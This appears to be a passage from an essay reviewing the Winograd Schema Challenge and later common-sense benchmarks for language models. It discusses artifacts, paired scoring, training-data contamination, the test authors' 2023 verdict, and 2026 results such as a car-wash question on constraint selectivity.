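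Elazar and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on WinoGrande, and it answered 89.7% of individual Winograd schema sentences correctly, with 28 mistakes in 272. It got both sentences right in 108 of the 136 pairs, or 79.4%, so each mistake fell in a different pair. In those 28 pairs, the model gave the same answer to both sentences, although the changed word reverses the correct answer.

Independent mistakes would account for most of the ten-point drop. If a model is right 89.7% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get both twins right 0.897² ≈ 80% of the time. The paired score is also far above the 25% expected from guessing. On non-associative items alone, the model scored 89.5% on single sentences and 79.1% on pairs, so the 37 associative items had little effect.

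### Removing the context

To look for subtler artifacts, Elazar and colleagues cut words from the sentences so that they should no longer be solvable. One version deletes both candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other keeps only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still has to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. Accuracy above chance suggests that it is using clues other than the situation described.

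| What the model reads | WSC273, single | WSC273, paired | WinoGrande, single | WinoGrande, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| Candidates deleted | 60.7% | 40.4% | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% | 53.1% | 22.3% |
| Chance | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

So WSC273 contains artifacts, and WinoGrande contains fewer. But the artifacts fall well short of explaining the result, since the model got about twice as many pairs right with the full sentence as with either damaged version. The WinoGrande scores are only for development questions that still have a twin. The model scored 78.3% on all the development questions, so the ones without twins were easier.

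In an appendix to the same paper, Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to fill the gap instead of comparing sentences. It again scored 89.7% on WSC273, and 80.9% when scored by pairs. But on the damaged sentences, its paired scores were only 29.8% and 22.3%, close to chance. RoBERTa could therefore reach the same accuracy while relying much less on artifacts, which further weakens the charge.

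### Testing without fine-tuning

The third charge was that models learn the necessary facts during fine-tuning. For example, one WSC273 sentence requires knowing that steel is strong, and a WinoGrande training question compares the hardness of a steel property and a wooden one. Elazar and colleagues argued that there are far too many common-sense facts to teach this way, so a fair test should use pretrained models without fine-tuning.

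They rewrote each question by replacing the pronoun with the correct noun and hiding the word that differs between the two sentences of a pair. The model then chose between the two possible words, such as "large" or "small" after "the trophy is too". On the WSC273 sentences that could take this form, RoBERTa scored 73.9%, and 47.8% when it had to get both sentences of a pair right. ALBERT, another relative of BERT, scored 78.8% and 57.6%. On WinoGrande, their paired scores were 12.5% and 20.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Scores this low mean that the models often preferred the same word whichever noun came before it.

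The claim in the paper's abstract that popular language models "perform randomly" under this test is true of WinoGrande but not of WSC273, where both models scored far above chance even on non-associative items. Elazar and colleagues gave more weight to WinoGrande because it has fewer artifacts. But AFLite had selected WinoGrande's questions for being hard for RoBERTa, so they are a poor measure of what RoBERTa learned in pretraining.

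Elazar and colleagues also measured how fine-tuning on more questions affected performance on WinoGrande. RoBERTa solved 17% of pairs with no training questions and 53% with 16,000, and they concluded that its ability came mostly from those questions. ALBERT, however, rose from 17% to 53% with only 2,000 questions, and another 14,000 raised it to 64%. Two thousand questions can cover very few facts about the world, so ALBERT may already have had much of the knowledge and learned from fine-tuning how to apply it. They mentioned this possibility and left it to future work.

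### Small rewordings

Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, tested the model that Sakaguchi and colleagues had released. They reworded all 285 sentences in the collection in seven ways that don't change the answer. They changed the tense, the number, the gender of the names or the voice (active or passive), inserted an adverb or a relative clause, or replaced words with synonyms and names with other names. Three crowd workers answered each question, and the majority's choice counted as the human answer.

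| | Original sentences | Reworded sentences (average) | Same answer after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, no fine-tuning | 69.8% | 64.3% | 79.3% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 88.4% | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| People | 97.9% | 94.4% | 94.3% |

Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa was brittle, and changing the gender of the names lowered its accuracy to 54%. The fine-tuned model was about as stable as people, though less accurate. Its accuracy was lowest on passive sentences, at 83.6%, perhaps because only about 5% of WinoGrande's training sentences are passive. Abdou and colleagues also scored the twins as pairs, a year before Elazar and colleagues did, and found that the fine-tuned RoBERTa was close to human performance while the other models were well behind.

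These results make it unlikely that the 90.1% depended on the exact wording of the test. But neither Abdou's group nor Elazar's reported how the fine-tuned RoBERTa did when the candidates were swapped, a change that BERT had handled poorly. Abdou and colleagues also left open whether fine-tuning had produced a real advance in reasoning, since people can handle the rewordings without first studying 40,000 similar questions.

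## Newer models and the verdict of the test's authors (2020–2026)

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, answered 241 of the 273 questions in WSC273 correctly (88.3%) without fine-tuning on Winograd problems, according to results collected by Kocijan and colleagues for their retrospective. GPT-2, also without fine-tuning, had answered 193 correctly in 2019. RoBERTa had answered 246 correctly after training on about 40,000 WinoGrande questions, but the difference of five between it and GPT-3 is well within the margin of error.

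GPT-3's result weakens the objection that models passed only because researchers had trained them for the test. Elazar and colleagues had argued that RoBERTa learned most of its ability from the fine-tuning questions, but GPT-3 had only learned to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. It could still use word associations in the test sentences that it had learned from that text.

Kocijan and colleagues concede that Elazar's group analysed systems trained on labelled examples and left out newer ones that learned from plain text alone. Elazar's group had also tested RoBERTa and ALBERT without fine-tuning, so the concession is slightly too broad, but both models were far smaller than GPT-3.

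### Had the models already seen the sentences?

A model trained on web text may have been trained on the test itself. The designers put their schemas online, and the trophy sentence has appeared in hundreds of articles about AI. Gevers and colleagues cite counts showing that two public collections of training text, RedPajama and The Pile, contain 58.2% and around 30% of the challenge's sentences, respectively. RoBERTa's training data also included web pages, so the same doubt applies to the 90.1% result.

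A copy of the sentence alone does not reveal what "it" refers to, but articles about the test often explain the answer. The usual check for contamination, which OpenAI used for GPT-3, is to search the training text for runs of 13 words that also occur in a test question. This requires access to all the training text and misses reworded copies. In 2020 Ali Emami and colleagues found that accuracy fell significantly when they minimized this overlap, so at least part of the high scores came from contamination.

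WinoGrande is less exposed because its creators never released the answers to its test questions. The answers to its development questions are public, and about 1.1% of those questions appeared online or in a large web archive between December 2020 and October 2023.

### WinoGrande after 2019

After WinoGrande came out, most researchers stopped reporting scores on WSC273, although its sentences are better written than WinoGrande's. The table shows how scores on WinoGrande rose. T5 is a language model from Google, and UNICORN is a version of T5 with further training on RAINBOW, a collection of common-sense tests.

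| Model | Year | Preparation for the task | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 2019 | Fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 79.1% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | No fine-tuning | 77.7% |
| T5, 3 billion adjustable numbers | 2020 | Fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 84.6% |
| T5 | 2020 | Fine-tuned on WinoGrande and question answering | 89.4% |
| UNICORN | 2021 | Fine-tuned on WinoGrande and RAINBOW | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | A few examples in the prompt | 87.5% |

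UNICORN came within three points of the human score of 94.0% less than two years after WinoGrande appeared, so the filtering that Sakaguchi and colleagues had used to remove artifacts delayed near-human scores only briefly. Kocijan and colleagues say this happened "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". But they offer no separate measurement of that progress, and a reader who thinks WinoGrande does measure common sense would take the same scores as evidence of progress.

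### WinoWhat

Gevers and colleagues tested whether models could still answer WinoGrande's development questions when each was reworded to put the blank at the end. If the trophy sentence were in the dataset, it might become "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because of the excessive size of the ___." Five language models drafted the new sentences. The researchers chose the best draft for each question and corrected 433 of them by hand. Three annotators checked a sample of 100, and all three accepted 85 of them.

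They then tested ten models from the LLaMA 2, Gemma 2 and OPT families, released from 2022 to 2024. Every model scored 6 to 12 points lower on the rewritten questions. The best model, the largest LLaMA 2, fell from 78% to 70%. They also sorted the questions by the kind of knowledge required (physical, social, numerical, spatial or temporal) and found that scores fell for every kind. They concluded that WinoGrande scores overstate how well language models reason.

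The scoring changed along with the sentences, however. For the original questions, Gevers and colleagues used Trinh and Le's partial scoring, which compares the probability of the words that follow each candidate. When the blank is at the end, no words follow it, so they added up the log-probabilities of the candidate's own tokens instead. This puts long and rare candidates at a disadvantage, which partial scoring had avoided. They think the new scoring measures pronoun resolution better and suggest it as a possible reason for the drop. Their setup also seems to have suited some models badly. The largest Gemma 2 scored only 66% on the original questions, although its developers had reported 83.7%.

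To find out whether memorisation explained the drop, they searched the training text of two older model families. The Pile, Pythia's training text, contained none of the development questions, but the largest Pythia model still fell from 63% to 52%. For LLaMA 1, they searched RedPajama and found 22 of the questions, all in academic papers that quoted them as examples. LLaMA 1 did not do significantly better on those 22 than on the rest. With so few questions, a moderate advantage could easily have gone unnoticed, but 22 out of 1,267 can't have changed the overall score much.

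They also rewrote 100 sentences from the original challenge, which many models had probably seen, and 100 WinoGrande test questions, which they probably had not. The averages for the ten models are:

| Questions | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge (100) | 82% | 58% |
| WinoGrande test (100) | 68% | 59% |
| WinoGrande development | 69% | 59% |

Rewriting removed the whole advantage that models had on the original challenge. Memorisation could explain this, as could the loss of word associations in the original wording, or the new scoring if the challenge's candidates vary more in length than WinoGrande's. The experiment can't separate these causes, but it shows that a high score on the published sentences is poor evidence of how models of this generation handle the same situation in other words. In earlier tests by Abdou and colleagues, RoBERTa fine-tuned on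 WinoGrande lost less than a point, but those rewordings were milder and didn't change the scoring.

### Choosing the right explanation

Ortiz's idea of asking programs for explanations became easier to apply in 2020, when Hongming Zhang and colleagues compiled *WinoWhy*, a dataset of correct and incorrect explanations for the WSC273 sentences. A model only has to recognise a good explanation. For the trophy sentence, it might have to prefer "large objects do not fit into small containers" to "trophies are valuable".

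Kocijan and colleagues report that models able to choose the right noun often could not choose the right explanation. This is evidence against the idea that the models reached their answers by reasoning from the relevant facts. However, crowd workers wrote the WinoWhy explanations, and some of the correct ones leave out steps, so a model could reject one for being incomplete. A later dataset, WinoLogic, avoids this problem because its creators derived each answer in formal logic before putting the derivation into English. The models tested date from 2022 or earlier, and most had not been trained to judge explanations.

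### The authors' verdict

The retrospective appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. Besides Davis and Morgenstern, its authors include Gary Marcus, who had organised the 2015 workshop where Weld gave his warning. They accept that Hofstadter and the other early critics were right. In their judgement, the challenge succeeded in being easy for people and easy to mark, but it failed as a test of common sense. They draw four lessons:

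1. Researchers should be cautious about using one problem as a stand-in for another. The designers had assumed that a program able to pass would have common sense, and also that it could act intelligently in general. They had arguments for both assumptions, but no solid ones.
2. A task does not dictate a method. People seem to use common sense to work out what "it" means, and the designers wrongly inferred that machines would have to do the same.
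3. A test should cover as much of its subject as possible. Only one of the schemas involves reasoning about what someone knows of another person's beliefs. None involves ethics, and hardly any involve crafts such as knitting, where rigid and flexible objects interact.
4. Tests that are easy to mark are often inconclusive. Had the designers required explanations, the authors admit, they would probably be writing about the problems of grading them.

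Although the Winograd Schema Challenge is easy to mark, a forecasting question about it ended without an agreed result. In *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, Anthony (2018) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the score. Their forecast was 88.7, close to what RoBERTa and GPT-3 scored on WSC273. Metaculus resolved the question as "ambiguous" in December 2020, probably because nobody had held another competition.

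If a machine can resolve pronouns without common sense, passing the test does not show whether it has common sense. The authors therefore needed other evidence for their claim that common sense remained unsolved. They pointed to GPT-3's failure on an example from a 1972 thesis about how children understand stories, and to errors by speech recognition, vision and robotic systems. Translation programs also did badly on Winograd-style sentences. To translate "The gardener used the shovel more than the rake because it was poorly made" into German, a program has to choose between a masculine pronoun for the rake and a feminine one for the shovel. Most of these failures belonged to systems other than the ones that had passed the challenge, so they show that the field had not solved common sense but are much weaker evidence of what RoBERTa or GPT-3 had learned.

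Their argument about transfer is stronger. A large object does not fit into a small container, whether someone is reading about a trophy, packing milk or programming a robot to load boxes. A model fine-tuned on pronoun questions might be able to use that fact only to resolve pronouns. They recommended harder tests, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions.

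### Common sense in current models

The same argument can support a more favourable view of newer models. If one model resolves pronouns, answers questions about everyday situations and judges distances in photographs, without separate training for each test, it is less likely to be using a different trick for every task. A simpler explanation is that it has knowledge it can use in all of them. This reasoning applies to general-purpose models from GPT-3 onwards, but not to the 2019 RoBERTa model, which its developers had fine-tuned for one format.

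Some recent results fit this view. Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, which has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording. The SimpleBench team used to state on its website that people outscored every model, the best being Claude Fable with 81.9%, but has since crossed that statement out. In *FlowBench* (2026), people correctly answered 87.2% of questions about relations such as which object is closer, and GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2%. On questions that required estimating whether objects were within a certain distance, people scored 71.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 85.6%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is approximate.

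Newer models do less well on reliability. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Independent mistakes would account for much of the drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time gives four correct answers in a row only 89% of the time. The researchers also based the questions on ones that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the models would probably score higher on ordinary easy questions.

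Most of the remaining errors had little to do with the kind of knowledge that Winograd schemas require. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and only 16 of the 544 questions were about common sense and physical reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy. One example in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows a photograph of a long shelf of law journals and asks whether two more books would fit. The gaps on the shelf have room for them, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered no on each of three attempts. Like the trophy question, this one is about whether something fits, but the models may have failed to see the gaps.

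Text questions give a clearer test of everyday knowledge. In February 2026 people on social media shared a question that many chat assistants got wrong: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? The assistants recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model might answer "drive" only because it always recommends driving. They therefore also asked about going to the car wash to buy a gift card, when walking is the better answer. A model that always gives the same answer gets one of the two questions wrong, as it would with Winograd's twins.

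They wrote 100 such pairs, most of them differing by only a word or two, and kept only pairs on which human raters largely agreed. If p₁ is how often a model chooses the option that the hidden constraint requires when the constraint applies, and p₂ is how often it chooses that option when the constraint does not apply, its selectivity is

S = p₁ − p₂

Selectivity is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that ignores the constraint. GPT-5.4 chose the option 92% of the time when it was required and 31% of the time when it was not, so its selectivity was 0.61.

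| | Constraint applies (p₁) | Constraint absent (p₂) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

Nine of the ten models tested were less selective than the raters. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint but often acted as if one existed when none did. The human figure is somewhat too high, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions. The 95% intervals for the four best models all include the human figure, so the test can't show that those models were worse than people.

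A further experiment suggests why weaker models fail. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. A model that factored in the need to have the car at the car wash would recommend driving at every distance. Six of the seven favoured walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Their preferences changed with distance much as they did for a trip to a coffee shop, except for a fixed shift towards driving. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer because it had little preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away.

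These were open models, mostly small ones, and the 100-pair test did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable. For the best models that Li and colleagues tested, the evidence supports the claim that several still apply everyday knowledge less selectively than people do, but no longer the broader claim that language models lack such knowledge.
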